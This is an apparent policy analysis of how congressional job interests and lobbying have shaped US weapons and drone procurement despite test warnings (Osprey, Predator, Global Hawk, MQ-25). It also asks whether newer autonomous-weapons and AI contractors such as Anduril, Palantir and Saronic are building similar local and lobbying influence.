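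The United States canceled the Sergeant York gun despite the money already spent on it, so heavy spending alone can't explain why Ajax survived. The Sergeant York's test results came out before the Army had bought most of the guns, so canceling could still avoid most of the cost. Britain, by contrast, had paid more than half the price of Ajax by the end of 2021. The US Army's Bradley troop carrier, whose disputed tests led Congress to require live-fire testing, was already in mass production and stayed in service.

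### Are such cases rare, or missing from the record?

To show clearly that local interests defeated a safety judgment, a case would need evidence that a warning from operators or testers reached legislators before they acted, and that they went against it because of local jobs. The Osprey supported local jobs, but the Marines also wanted it. Soldiers warned about Ajax, but there is no proof that ministers ignored them because of jobs. The Sergeant York doesn't qualify because the testers' objections prevailed.

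Three cases are too few to show that local jobs almost never prevail over safety objections. If an analyst drew three disputes at random and found no clear case of it, the true share could still be as high as 63 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. These three were also not drawn at random. They are famous because people died or fell ill, or because a weapon failed publicly, which makes the warnings easier to find. Less notorious weapons may have drawn similar warnings that nobody outside the program has seen.

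Much of the evidence is also secret. The Pentagon treats many findings of its safety investigations as privileged, partly so that officials can use them to prevent further accidents. According to the Congressional Research Service, Pentagon rules allow the chair and senior minority member of an Armed Services Committee to review requested parts of a report during a briefing, but they may not share what they learn with other members. The House Oversight Committee asked for Osprey accident records in December 2023 and was still waiting the following June, according to *Congress still waiting on Osprey crash, safety documents from Pentagon* (Copp, 2024). In September 2025, it was unclear whether the Pentagon had sent them.

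Local interest is much easier to trace, because legislators put out press releases about jobs and sign public letters to protect them. A conflict between jobs and safety may therefore look to outsiders like an ordinary dispute over how many aircraft the country needs, which would make clear conflicts between the two seem rarer than they are.

But there is also good reason to think they really are uncommon, because a crew's warning has to pass through the service that wants the weapon before it reaches a legislator. With both the Osprey and Ajax, people inside the military falsified, softened or failed to pass on such information, so a politician who wanted to protect a factory often had no warning to overcome. The unreleased Osprey files might show whether members from Texas or Pennsylvania ever received a specific warning about the clutch or the gearbox, and what they did next.

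## Has Congress pushed drones on unwilling services before?

Congress has tried several times to make the services adopt drones faster than they wanted, but it usually failed unless a senior officer wanted the same thing. The clearest exception is the Global Hawk Block 30, a spy drone that Congress stopped the Air Force from retiring in 2012. By then it was built in a California factory and had suppliers in 36 states. The services objected mainly to drones' cost and poor performance, not their safety, although early drones crashed far more often than crewed aircraft.

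### The Predator's backers

No service had asked for the Predator, a slow, propeller-driven drone that first flew in July 1994. Pentagon leaders wanted an aircraft to monitor the former Yugoslavia, and Congress paid for the Predator directly rather than through a service's budget. General Atomics, a private company in San Diego, built it under a Pentagon program for trying out new technology quickly. The Navy and the Air Force declined to run its first missions over Bosnia in 1995, so the Army led them.

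The Air Force became interested because of its chief of staff, General Ronald Fogleman. Whittle (2011) reports in *Predator's Big Safari* that Fogleman expected a gap in airborne reconnaissance as older jets retired. He also thought the Army was the wrong service to fly drones, according to the National Security Archive. In July 1995 he set up a Predator squadron before the Pentagon had decided which service would get the aircraft. In April 1996 the defense secretary assigned the Air Force to fly the Predator but left development and purchasing to the Navy.

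Representative Jerry Lewis, a California Republican on the House defense spending subcommittee, helped Fogleman get the rest. Lewis put a provision in the House's fiscal 1998 intelligence bill to transfer the Navy's remaining authority and money to the Air Force. The accompanying report also urged the Air Force to use Big Safari, an office that bought special equipment quickly and was largely exempt from the usual requirements studies and operational tests. House and Senate negotiators dropped both items because that year's defense authorization bill returned all drone programs to the services. In 1998 the Air Force took full control of the Predator and put Big Safari in charge of buying it. Congress had given the Air Force's top officer what he wanted, but it had also encouraged the service to skip much of the normal testing.

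Local interest probably made the Californians more eager. General Atomics had a flight center at El Mirage, in San Bernardino County, much of which Lewis represented. Randy Cunningham, another California Republican on the subcommittee, represented the San Diego area, where the company was based. The Center for Public Integrity's *Top Gun Travel* (2006) reports that the subcommittee earmarked millions of dollars for the Predator year after year. Thomas Cassidy, who ran the company's aircraft business, doubted that the drone would have existed without early support from Congress.

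The same investigation found that between 2000 and mid-2005 General Atomics spent about $660,000 on 86 trips for members of Congress, their staff and spouses. Boeing spent about $13,000 on such travel and Northrop Grumman about $12,000. Lewis was one of two members who went on a General Atomics trip, and aides took the rest. But most of the foreign trips were in 2004 and 2005, when the company was trying to sell the drone abroad, so they can't explain why Congress backed it in the 1990s.

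Lewis later said that earmarks had sped up the Predator by two or three years, in time for use in Bosnia. Jeff Flake, an Arizona Republican who opposed earmarks, replied that the program already existed and Congress was only deciding how much to spend on it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. But the Los Angeles Times' *Low-Key California Congressman Wages High-Stakes Battle Over F-22* describes how Lewis challenged the first purchases of that expensive fighter in 1999, when he chaired the subcommittee. Lockheed assembled the F-22 in Georgia, though, so opposing it carried less political risk for Lewis at home.

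### Arming the Predator

Congress had less success when it pushed the Pentagon to arm drones. In 1996 Curt Weldon, the Pennsylvania Republican who had defended the Osprey, sponsored $10 million to test guided weapons on a Predator or a similar aircraft. He called this "the next logical step". General Atomics, which made the Predator, was across the country from his district, so he probably wasn't trying to bring work home. The Pentagon opposed the idea, and House and Senate negotiators dropped it.

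The Air Force's own experience in the 1999 Kosovo war led it to modify the Predator. Controllers could see Serbian vehicles on the drone's video but struggled to describe their location to pilots flying above the clouds. The Air Force gave Big Safari three weeks to add a laser that could mark targets for other aircraft. The first test flight over a bombing range took place a day before the deadline, although the front landing gear collapsed when the drone landed.

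After the war, Air Combat Command, which ran the Predator squadrons, removed the lasers because they were not an official requirement. General John Jumper, who took over the command in early 2000, was furious. That June he ordered Big Safari to plan for arming the Predator with Hellfire missiles. Whittle thinks much of the urgency came from the White House, which wanted a way to kill Osama bin Laden. An armed Predator fired its first missile in combat on October 7, 2001, the first night of the war in Afghanistan.

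Nobody knew how the missile's exhaust would affect such a light aircraft, and the Air Force had to check that an armed drone would not violate a 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union on ground-launched missiles. But engineers could test the exhaust, and legislators did not have to force the Air Force to proceed despite either concern.

In a history summarized in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Big UAV Lie, Demolished*, Thomas Ehrhard rejects the popular explanation that the earlier delay happened because fighter pilots disliked aircraft that did not need them. Ehrhard found that Air Force leaders had often pursued drones enthusiastically, sometimes before the technology was ready. The service flew more than 3,400 drone missions in the Vietnam era and gave up on drones afterward because they were expensive and worked less well than the alternatives.

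Ehrhard was special assistant to the Air Force chief of staff when the study came out, which is a reason for some caution. The National Security Archive says many Air Force pilots did disdain drones. Both accounts can be true. Pilots' culture may have slowed the Predator, but it did not stop Generals Fogleman and Jumper, who wanted it and, as fighter pilots themselves, could order the others to cooperate.

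### One third of the strike fleet by 2010

In early 2000 Senator John Warner, the Virginia Republican who chaired the Armed Services Committee, proposed a much bigger push. He wanted a third of the aircraft that strike deep inside enemy territory to be uncrewed by 2010, and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. Congress adopted both as goals in section 220 of the fiscal 2001 NDAA. Warner's committee added $246.3 million to speed up the technology.

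The safety of American troops was one of Warner's arguments for buying drones in an interview for Government Executive's *Senate chairman pushes unmanned warfare* (2000). He said that after a war in Kosovo with no American combat deaths, the country would never again accept losses like those in Vietnam or Korea, so machines should take on the most dangerous missions. He also thought advanced technology would attract recruits, who could learn skills that paid well in civilian life.

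A local motive is hard to find. Warner planned to give the money to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA is based in Virginia, but it hires companies and universities around the country to do the work.

The services were not especially unwilling either. Paul Hoeper, the Army's acquisition chief, called the plan "a great idea", because uncrewed vehicles would not need tons of armor. Air Force leaders said they would welcome any drone that could spare a pilot's life, although Warner's staff director had to assure them that he was not trying to push pilots out of the cockpit. Philip Condit, Boeing's chief executive, thought the machines could be developed without much difficulty but expected the problem to be money, because the Pentagon was about to buy three new types of crewed fighter.

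Condit was largely right about the money, and the military missed both goals. In 2010 it had no uncrewed aircraft for deep strikes. According to *History of the Navy UCLASS Program Requirements* (Gertler, 2015), the Pentagon had merged the Air Force's and Navy's combat drone projects, then ended the joint program in 2006 and told the Air Force to develop a new bomber instead. The Army had planned uncrewed combat vehicles as part of Future Combat Systems, which Defense Secretary Robert Gates broke up in 2009.

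Drones did spread quickly in other roles. By 2012 they made up about 41 percent of US military aircraft, but most of these were Ravens, small surveillance drones that soldiers launch by hand. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had created demand for video of the ground rather than for strikes on well-defended countries. Section 220 set no penalty for missing its goal, so it gave the services little reason to choose drones over the fighters they were already buying.

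### Global Hawk against the U-2

In the 1990s Congress was more likely to protect crewed spy planes from drones than to force drones on the Air Force. Pentagon leaders wanted the Global Hawk, a drone that can fly for more than a day, to replace the U-2, a piloted spy plane that dates from the 1950s. Lockheed, which made the U-2, and its supporters in Congress resisted. The Pentagon office that had promoted drones over the U-2 lost its backing in Congress and closed in 1998.

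Legislators who wanted to save a drone had less influence. DarkStar, a stealthy drone that Boeing and Lockheed were building, had crashed on its second flight, in 1996, and its cost was rising. The chairman of the House intelligence committee and Representative Norm Dicks of Washington state, where Boeing then had its headquarters, warned that canceling it would be premature. The Pentagon canceled it anyway in January 1999.

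By 2012 the Global Hawk had strong support of its own. The Center for Public Integrity reported in 2013 that Northrop Grumman's fliers for Congress listed 3,483 company employees working on the aircraft in 22 states, and 303 suppliers. Final assembly took place in Palmdale, California, in the district of Howard "Buck" McKeon, the Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee.

The Air Force proposed that year to stop buying the Block 30 Global Hawk, put the 18 it had already ordered into storage, and keep flying the U-2. General Norton Schwartz, the chief of staff, said that this would save $2.5 billion over five years and that both aircraft cost about $32,000 an hour to fly, according to AIN's *U.S. Air Force Defends Global Hawk Grounding Decision* (2012). Northrop disputed how the Air Force had calculated the hourly cost. Another general pointed out that the U-2 usually flew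 from bases closer to its targets, so it spent fewer hours getting there.

The drone also performed badly. In May 2011 DOT&E reported that the Block 30 was "not operationally effective" for near-continuous surveillance. The drones had to spend 55 percent of a 30-day period over a target collecting useful intelligence, and they achieved less than half of that. Important parts kept failing, and a sensor for intercepting radar and radio signals did not reliably produce useful intelligence.

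The Senate Armed Services Committee accepted the Air Force's proposal, but its House counterpart rejected it. The House version prevailed in the final fiscal 2013 NDAA, which barred the Air Force from spending money "to retire, prepare to retire, or place in storage" any Block 30, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The law required the service to keep the drones usable until the end of 2014, at about $260 million a year. Congress also told it to spend up to $443 million on three more, combining a purchase with the kind of retirement ban that protects crewed aircraft.

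Local interest seems to have mattered. Both Armed Services committees had heard the Air Force's case, and the one that rejected it was chaired by McKeon, whose district included the factory. Northrop's employees and political action committee gave him at least $113,000 from 2009 to mid-2013, compared with $28,950 in the previous four years. Roscoe Bartlett, the Maryland Republican whose subcommittee drafted the measure, later said that colleagues on the committee "see the military as a jobs program". But he also said that the Air Force had never convinced him that scrapping new drones would save money.

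There were other reasons to keep the Block 30. Commanders overseas wanted more surveillance, which was the official justification for the law. Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to storing new aircraft in favor of the U-2, with its 50- or 60-year-old technology. McKeon's district also had work on the U-2, which Lockheed overhauls in Palmdale, although Northrop's production line probably had more to lose.

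The Air Force had also weakened its own case. In early 2011, it asked to retire all 33 U-2s in favor of the Block 30, which was doing poorly in tests at the time. The Pentagon's procurement chief told Congress that year that the Global Hawk program was essential to national security. The Air Force seems to have changed its mind more because of the cap on defense spending that Congress passed in August 2011 than because of the test report.

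The Pentagon reversed its position again in 2014, when Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel said that the Global Hawk's operating costs had fallen and proposed to keep the drone and retire the U-2. Congress then protected the U-2 as well. The Air Force bought the three extra Block 30s and flew the fleet until fiscal 2022, when Congress allowed it to retire the remaining 20.

This is still the clearest case of Congress going against both a service and an unfavorable DOT&E report it had already received. The report was about whether the drone could do its job, not whether it endangered anyone. If Congress treated an unreliable AI system the same way, a supplier with enough jobs in the right district could probably keep the system in service for years.

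### The Navy's carrier drone

In its dispute with Congress over a drone for aircraft carriers, the Navy wanted a less ambitious aircraft than several leading legislators did. Gertler traces how the requirements changed up to 2013:

| Year | Program | Main purpose | Where it would fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Navy combat drone | Scouting for crewed strike aircraft | Defended airspace |
| 2003 | Joint program with the Air Force | Strikes, including on air defenses | Deep inside enemy territory |
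| 2006 | New Navy program | Strikes and surveillance | High-threat areas |
| 2011 | UCLASS | Surveillance and precision strikes | Heavily defended airspace |
| 2013 | UCLASS, revised | Surveillance with light strikes | Mostly undefended airspace |
| 2016 | MQ-25 Stingray | Refueling fighters in the air | Within reach of the carrier's fighters |

The largest retreat came in December 2012, when a council of senior officers from all the services made affordability the top priority for UCLASS, the proposed surveillance and strike drone. The Pentagon's head of uncrewed aircraft said the budget was the reason for the reduced strike role. The Navy had been willing to try the technology. It spent more than $1.4 billion on a demonstration program, and in 2013 an experimental drone took off from a carrier and landed on one.

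Randy Forbes, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on sea power, urged the Navy to reconsider. In a March 2015 letter quoted by the Dupuy Institute, Senator John McCain, by then chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, told the defense secretary that the Navy's first combat drone had to be able to make precision strikes in contested areas. His committee also authorized $375 million for competing prototypes, intending to change the Navy's requirements, according to Defense Daily's *McCain*.

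These members seem to have had mainly strategic motives. Chinese missiles could force carriers to stay so far from the coast that their fighters would struggle to reach targets, and a long-range strike drone might solve that problem. Forbes may also have had a local interest, since the Navy's carriers are built in Virginia and a longer reach would make them easier to justify, but McCain had no comparable stake.

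The Navy chose a tanker anyway. Its Super Hornet fighters spent part of their time refueling other aircraft, which a drone could do instead. Aerospace America reported that the Navy considered this the right choice for its budget and the state of the technology. Some critics saw a bureaucracy protecting its crewed jets. But Janes reported that an admiral later told legislators the Navy wanted to learn to launch, land and move a drone around a crowded deck before giving it harder missions. This is the closest any of these services came to a safety argument, and it was a reason to go slowly rather than to refuse the aircraft.

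Even the simpler drone is behind schedule. The Congressional Research Service's *MQ-25 Stingray* (2026) reports that the first development model built for the Navy flew in April 2026, five years late, and that the aircraft may not be ready for service until 2029. The Pentagon expects 76 aircraft to cost $19.4 billion. The Navy still has no carrier drone in service, a quarter of a century after Congress endorsed the idea in the same section of law as Warner's one-third goal.

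The Navy has since approved production of the aircraft before finishing its own tests. In 2023 the Pentagon's inspector general recommended that the Navy either delay the start of production until it had done enough tests or update its assessment of the risks. The Navy updated the assessment and postponed some decisions, but it approved low-rate production in May 2026, one month after the first flight and about three years before it expects to finish flight tests. Congress, which by then wanted the same aircraft as the Navy, had provided an extra $100 million in 2025 to speed up production.

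### Would safety objections have been justified?

Early drones were unreliable enough to justify a warning. In the years up to 2003, Predators had roughly 30 to 45 serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours, around ten times the rate of the F-16 fighter. The Center for Public Integrity found that Predators accounted for almost 10 percent of the Air Force's major crashes from October 1999 to June 2005, despite being only a small fraction of its fleet. Three of the first seven Global Hawks had crashed by July 2002, though they had flown too few hours for a precise accident rate to mean much.

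Before the Predator became famous, DOT&E's early assessments criticized its reliability. A 2001 report found that the drone was poor at locating targets, had ineffective communications and could not handle even rain. On its first deployment, over Bosnia, ice on the wings had kept it from flying almost 60 percent of its missions. The Air Force still used it in Afghanistan, and neither the service nor Congress treated the testers' findings as a reason to stop.

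That was easier to defend with a drone than with an Osprey, because no crew died when a drone crashed. A Predator cost about $2.5 million at the time, and commanders could accept losing some in return for hours of video. In June 2000 Ehrhard predicted that drones would not be widely used for attacks until they were as reliable as crewed aircraft, but the military used them that way before they were.

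The danger to other aircraft did affect where the Predator was based. The Air Force first wanted to base its Predators at Beale, in northern California, but the Federal Aviation Administration would not exempt them from the rule that pilots must be able to see and avoid other planes, so the squadron went to a remote airfield in Nevada. The FAA, a civilian regulator with the power to refuse, had more effect on where the Predator flew than the military's testers had on whether it flew.

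Crash rates also don't measure the risk of attacking the wrong people. In January 2006 several Predators struck a Pakistani village in an attempt to kill al-Qaeda's second-in-command. Pakistani authorities later said that he was not there and that the attack had killed 18 civilians, according to media reports cited by the Center for Public Integrity. The authorities blamed faulty intelligence, which more reliable aircraft would not have fixed.

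## Do AI suppliers have the local jobs and lobbying power of older contractors?

AI companies have quickly increased their lobbying, but they still spend much less on it than the largest defense contractors, and most of the factory jobs they have promised don't exist yet. Software companies such as Palantir, which sells data analysis and targeting tools to the military, may never need many factories. Companies that make drones and uncrewed boats need them, and are starting to build the kind of local support that has protected older weapons.

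### Lobbying and campaign money

In July 2026 the journalist Bernice Yeung examined nine AI companies for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*. Each had recently won an award from the Pentagon's AI office or owned a large stake in a company that had. Their spending on defense lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Between 2022 and 2024, the companies and their employees increased by about 60 percent their contributions to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy.

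The growth is real, but it probably looks more typical than it is because Yeung chose companies that had already won Pentagon business. Companies that began within the decade started from zero, so they could only show an increase. And 2024 was a presidential election year, when donors usually give more.

The largest contractors still spend far more on lobbying than the AI companies do. At the rate POGO reported for early 2026, six of them would spend about $85 million a year, 11 times as much as the nine AI companies. However, POGO's figure may include lobbying on subjects other than defense.

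The gap looks different when lobbying is compared with sales. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, gives lobbying and sales figures for two older contractors and two newer ones. Anduril, the fourth company in the table, makes drones and other autonomous weapons.

| Company | Lobbying, 2025 | Defense revenue, fiscal 2025 | Lobbying per $1 million of defense revenue |
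|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | $11.7 million | $76 billion | about $150 |
| RTX | $10.6 million | $35 billion | about $300 |
| Palantir | $4.4 million | $903 million | about $4,900 |
| Anduril | $1.7 million | $912 million | about $1,900 |

For each dollar of defense revenue, Palantir spent over 30 times as much on lobbying as Lockheed. This is partly because Palantir also sells to immigration authorities and private companies, and some of its lobbying presumably concerns that work. Even a small company also needs a Washington office. But Palantir's lobbying spending about doubled between 2020 and 2025 and Anduril's tripled, while Lockheed's and RTX's fell slightly.

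Palantir has since increased its lobbying spending again. Legis1 (2026), a service that tracks lobbying disclosures, reports that the company spent $1.98 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $2.08 million in the second. At that pace it would spend more than $8 million this year, about 70 percent of Lockheed's 2025 total, although its defense revenue is roughly 1 percent of Lockheed's. Legis1's figures for the last three quarters of 2025 add up to $4.48 million, so Toh and Ayoub's total for the whole year is probably too low.

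AI investors and companies are also spending on elections. In August 2025, a group that included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's cofounder Greg Brockman created Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Toh and Ayoub report that Leading the Future opposes candidates "looking to slow down AI deployment". Its founders modeled it on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that spent heavily to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. Meta has also announced a super PAC. OpenAI employees, by contrast, are backing the Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger regulation.

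These groups mainly fight over AI regulation in general rather than over particular weapons, but they give AI companies influence that does not depend on local jobs. A factory gives a company influence with the few members of Congress who represent the area, while a super PAC can spend against any member, even where no AI company employs anyone. A super PAC could therefore put pressure on a member who asked for stricter testing of military AI, though these groups are not known to have done so.

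### People who move between companies and government

Several senior officials in the second Trump administration came from companies that sell military technology or invest in it. Michael Obadal, a former senior director at Anduril, became undersecretary of the Army in September 2025 and oversees its business operations and acquisition strategy. Toh and Ayoub report that he promised to give up his remaining Anduril stock and stay out of most decisions affecting the company's finances. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was previously an executive at Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI systems and sells AI tools to the military.

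Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, cofounded a private equity firm that invests heavily in Pentagon contractors. His office can waive the senior review of autonomous weapons when there is an urgent military need. That is a potential conflict of interest, but not evidence that he has misused the power.

The Army also made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, including Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar. They advise the Army on using AI. The Army says they will have no part in its contracts with private companies, but Toh and Ayoub argue that the executives' advice could still lead the Army to buy more of what their companies sell.

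Companies also hire former members and staff of Congress as lobbyists. In May 2026 Palantir registered a new lobbying firm, Anchor & Arrow, whose president had worked for the House Armed Services Committee. Another of its lobbyists had worked for Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, according to Legis1. A federal *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists Chris Stewart, a member of the House from 2013 to 2023, among those who lobbied both chambers that winter on AI and data tools for the military.

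Older contractors have hired retired generals and congressional staff for decades, so the new companies are catching up in this respect. Allies inside the Pentagon may matter more, because a company has less need of a legislator if officials already want its product and can put it in the budget themselves.

### What investors add

Venture capital investment in defense technology grew from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which cites the financial data company PitchBook. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz also hired three lobbying firms after Trump's election, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Tech bros go to Washington*, a report on a 2025 conference at the Capitol. A founder of a defense company told the magazine that Silicon Valley was following the "game" that Lockheed and Boeing play.

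Andreessen and Blake Masters, another investor in defense technology, also sit on a new board that advises the Pentagon on policy. The president's eldest son is a partner at 1789 Capital, which has invested in Reflection AI. Reflection is one of the companies that agreed in spring 2026 to provide AI for the Pentagon's classified networks.

Private money can also let a supplier promise local jobs before it has a production contract. Anduril announced its Ohio drone factory in January 2025, but the Air Force awarded production contracts for the drone only in June 2026 (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). Ohio's politicians therefore had thousands of promised jobs to protect 17 months before the government decided to start production, although Anduril had been developing the drone for the Air Force since 2024.

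Investors will eventually want their money back, which gives the companies another reason to seek steady orders. Anduril hopes to go public within two years, and its chief business officer says it wants a larger share of Pentagon spending, according to *Anduril says Wall Street is next* (Salley, 2026).

### Software leaves few local jobs to defend

The Army can give Palantir's software to another thousand soldiers without creating any factory work. The company needs engineers and support staff, but they can work in a few offices, and a district with an Army base gains few jobs when the soldiers there start using the software. The data centers that run much of it also help legislators little with local voters, who opposed them in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted in November 2026.

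Legis1 says that Palantir's lobbying has focused on parts of the budget such as Army intelligence, command of space forces and Air Force data analysis. These pay for software and have no obvious home district. The company's supporters in Congress don't need a local stake either. Senator Kevin Cramer met Palantir in September 2025 to discuss modernizing shipbuilding, although his state, North Dakota, has no coast.

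Without local jobs, a company may find it harder to win over members of Congress who dislike its other work. Several Democrats have attacked Palantir over its data tools and its contracts with immigration authorities. Thorpe's research suggests that local defense jobs might have helped with Democrats in particular, but Palantir has few to offer.

Anduril can offer much more to a politician of either party. In October 2026 it announced a $3.7 billion shipyard at Sparrows Point, Maryland, on the site of a steel mill that closed in 2012, and it expects the yard to create 3,100 jobs. gCaptain's *New Maryland Defense Shipyard Gets $6.6 Billion Commitment and Trump Visit* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the project as a "rare political alignment" between President Trump and Wes Moore, Maryland's Democratic governor. The two then argued over who deserved credit, according to CBS News' *Moore,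 Trump clash over credit for major Baltimore County jobs project* (2026).

Anduril's Maryland yard will make torpedo tubes and other parts for crewed Virginia-class submarines, not AI, under a $2.9 billion Navy contract. The state and Baltimore County plan to contribute about $481 million, if local legislators approve. So some of Anduril's growing local support will come from building parts for the kind of weapon that its drones are supposed to make less important. Trump also said, without explaining how, that taxpayers would own 40 percent of the yard. That would give the government a financial interest in one of its own suppliers.

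### Anduril's drone factory in Ohio

Anduril's factory in Pickaway County, Ohio, south of Columbus, is the best test so far of whether a company that specializes in autonomous weapons can build the kind of local base that older contractors have. The factory makes the FQ-44 Fury, an uncrewed jet meant to fly alongside the Air Force's crewed fighters, and could eventually produce up to 12 a month.

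Anduril promised to create 4,008 jobs, add $530 million a year in payroll and invest at least $910.5 million in Ohio within ten years in return for public money, according to JobsOhio, the state's economic development corporation. The company must then maintain the jobs and payroll for another 20 years. JobsOhio is giving Anduril $310 million. The state also approved a 30-year tax credit worth an estimated $450 million, the second largest of its kind in Ohio after one for the chipmaker Intel, according to Axios' *Anduril promises major job growth for state tax breaks* (2025).

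Together these come to about $190,000 for each promised job, or roughly 17 months of the average salary Anduril expects to pay there. Ohio pays the grant in stages and can hold the company to its commitments, so it should not lose all of this money if Anduril doesn't create the jobs.

Anduril's Ohio plant had about 140 workers when the company showed off its first finished drone in July 2026 (Donaldson, *Anduril Industries shows off first Ohio-built autonomous drone*, 2026). The main hangar was unfinished and a second building was only a shell (WYSU, *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line*, 2026). By October 19, the workforce had passed 300, according to company figures (J News Network, *Anduril’s Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees*, 2026).

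That is under 8 percent of the promised total, but it isn't a sign of failure, because Anduril has until 2035. It needs to add about 400 workers a year, and it hired around 160 in those 12 weeks. For now the plant has less than half as many workers as the tank plant in Lima, Ohio, had in 2012, when Congress fought to keep that plant open. If Anduril keeps its promise, its plant will have almost six times as many workers as Lima had then.

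Ohio's Republican governor, Mike DeWine, attended the unveiling and praised the company. The drone's rudder carried the state flag and the words "Birthplace of Aviation". Farmers in the county opposed the factory and tried to force a local vote on it, but a state law blocked zoning referendums, according to Farm and Dairy's *Anduril weapons factory puts Ohio farmers in fight for local control* (2026).

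### Saronic's boatyard in Louisiana

Saronic builds uncrewed boats and ships for the Navy. In April 2025 it bought a small shipyard with 35 workers in Franklin, Louisiana, and by the end of the year it employed more than 100 people there. It is spending $300 million to expand the yard. Louisiana Economic Development's announcement, *Saronic Technologies Investing $300 Million to Expand Franklin Shipyard*, gives a total of 3,200 jobs, but only 1,500 of these would be at Saronic. The rest are the state's estimate of jobs created indirectly at other businesses.

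Louisiana offered much less money than Ohio, with a $2 million performance-based grant, $3 million for buildings and infrastructure, and help with training. The $5 million comes to about $3,300 per direct job, but Saronic also expects to use a state program that rewards companies for creating well-paid jobs, which could cost much more.

The yard could still matter more to St. Mary Parish than the Ohio plant does to Columbus. The parish has fewer than 50,000 people, and the new jobs should pay 46 percent more than the local average. Thorpe would expect a weapons plant to influence a legislator most in a place like this.

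Saronic is also spreading out geographically. It tests its largest vessel, the 180-foot Marauder, in Gulfport, Mississippi, according to MarineLink's *Saronic Selects Port of Gulfport for Marauder On-Water Testing* (2026). Schuler (2026) reported in *Saronic Starts Construction on $3 Billion Texas Shipyard* that the company began building a much larger shipyard in Brownsville, Texas, in September 2026. The company forecasts up to 10,000 jobs there within a decade, according to MarineLink's *Saronic Picks Texas for New $3B Shipyard* (2026).

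| Site | Main product | Direct jobs promised | Jobs so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril, Pickaway County, Ohio | Combat drones | 4,008 by 2035 | More than 300 in October 2026 |
| Saronic, Franklin, Louisiana | Uncrewed ships | 1,500 | More than 100 in late 2025 |
| Saronic, Brownsville, Texas | Large ships | Up to 10,000 within a decade | Under construction |
| Anduril, Sparrows Point, Maryland | Parts for crewed submarines | 3,100 | Due to open by 2030 |

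These sites would create almost 19,000 jobs if every promise were kept. So far, the two in operation employ about 400 workers in total, and schedules have begun to slip slightly. Saronic first expected to finish its Louisiana expansion by the end of 2026, but MarineLink's *JE Dunn, Alberici Place Final Beam in $300m Saronic Expansion* (2026) gives a completion date of early 2027.

Political engineering is one explanation for why the plants are in so many states. Toh and Ayoub suggest that Anduril "may be borrowing from this playbook", because it also has factories in Mississippi and Georgia and plans one in Rhode Island. But shipbuilders need deep water and skilled welders, which the Gulf Coast has, and state subsidies also give companies a reason to choose one site over another. A company that only wanted votes would spread small amounts of work over many more districts.

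### Have local legislators asked Congress for the money?

A factory affects what the military buys only if someone in Washington acts on its behalf. Donaldson's account of the Ohio unveiling and Louisiana's announcement of the Franklin expansion quote governors, company executives and local officials, but neither mentions a member of Congress asking for money for the Fury or the Marauder in a defense bill. This omission is weak evidence that nobody asked, because Congress does not name the sponsors of most additions to defense bills.

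The companies may not have needed to ask local members of Congress for help. The Air Force itself chose the Fury. The Navy gave Saronic a production contract for the Marauder after an evaluation at sea that included more than 140 scenarios, according to *Saronic Wins Navy Production Contract for 180-Foot Autonomous Surface Vessel* (Schuler, 2026). Local members will face a harder choice when a service tries to cut its order, or when testers report that one of these machines does not work.

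The clearest documented congressional additions for uncrewed aircraft with a local link are older ones, for the Predator and for three extra Global Hawks in fiscal 2013. These cases show that members of Congress will defend an uncrewed aircraft much as they would a crewed one if it supports enough jobs. They are weaker evidence about AI, since people on the ground flew the Predator by remote control.

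Members of Congress with plants in their states have shown an interest in the companies, but the plants may not be the reason. Mike Johnson of Louisiana, the Speaker of the House, told the technology executives at the 2025 conference that they "always have a welcome mat here at the Capitol", Responsible Statecraft reported. Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, also spoke there. Both men's positions would explain their attendance even if neither state had a plant, and members from South Dakota and Indiana came too.

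The way the Air Force is buying the Fury could reduce the conflict between local jobs and safety. Anduril and General Atomics are building two different aircraft, while six other companies compete to develop the software that flies them, according to Novelly. If testers find the software unsafe, the Air Force could replace it without closing either factory, so Ohio's members would have little reason to object. They would find it harder to accept a fault in the aircraft itself or a software problem that delayed orders for years.

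### Would local interests speed up AI or slow it down?

One prediction is that as AI companies' factories grow, members of Congress will defend their products as they do those of older contractors, perhaps even when the products test badly. A competing prediction is that members will protect the tanks, helicopters and fighters that already support jobs in their districts, which would leave less money for AI.

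The plans for new factories support the first prediction, and the Global Hawk and the Osprey do too. Congress protected the Global Hawk despite a bad test report, and the Osprey had defenders long before full production.

But Anduril's political base is still small. The company has plants, or plans for them, in at least six states: California, Mississippi, Georgia, Ohio, Rhode Island and Maryland. Lockheed said that the F-22 supported jobs in 44 states, which have 88 senators, but only 40 senators voted to keep buying it in 2009. The same proportion of the 12 senators from Anduril's states would be five or six votes. The comparison is unfair to Anduril in one way, because Lockheed's count of states included its suppliers and the count for Anduril does not.

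More evidence now supports the second prediction, mainly because crewed weapons still receive so much more money. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, about 4 percent of what it had requested the year before for all equipment, research and testing. Even some of that $13.4 billion presumably goes to older contractors, such as Boeing, which builds the Navy's refueling drone. Crewed aircraft also have pilots, mechanics and bases, and Congress can protect an existing fleet by barring its retirement, which it cannot do for a weapon the military has not yet bought.

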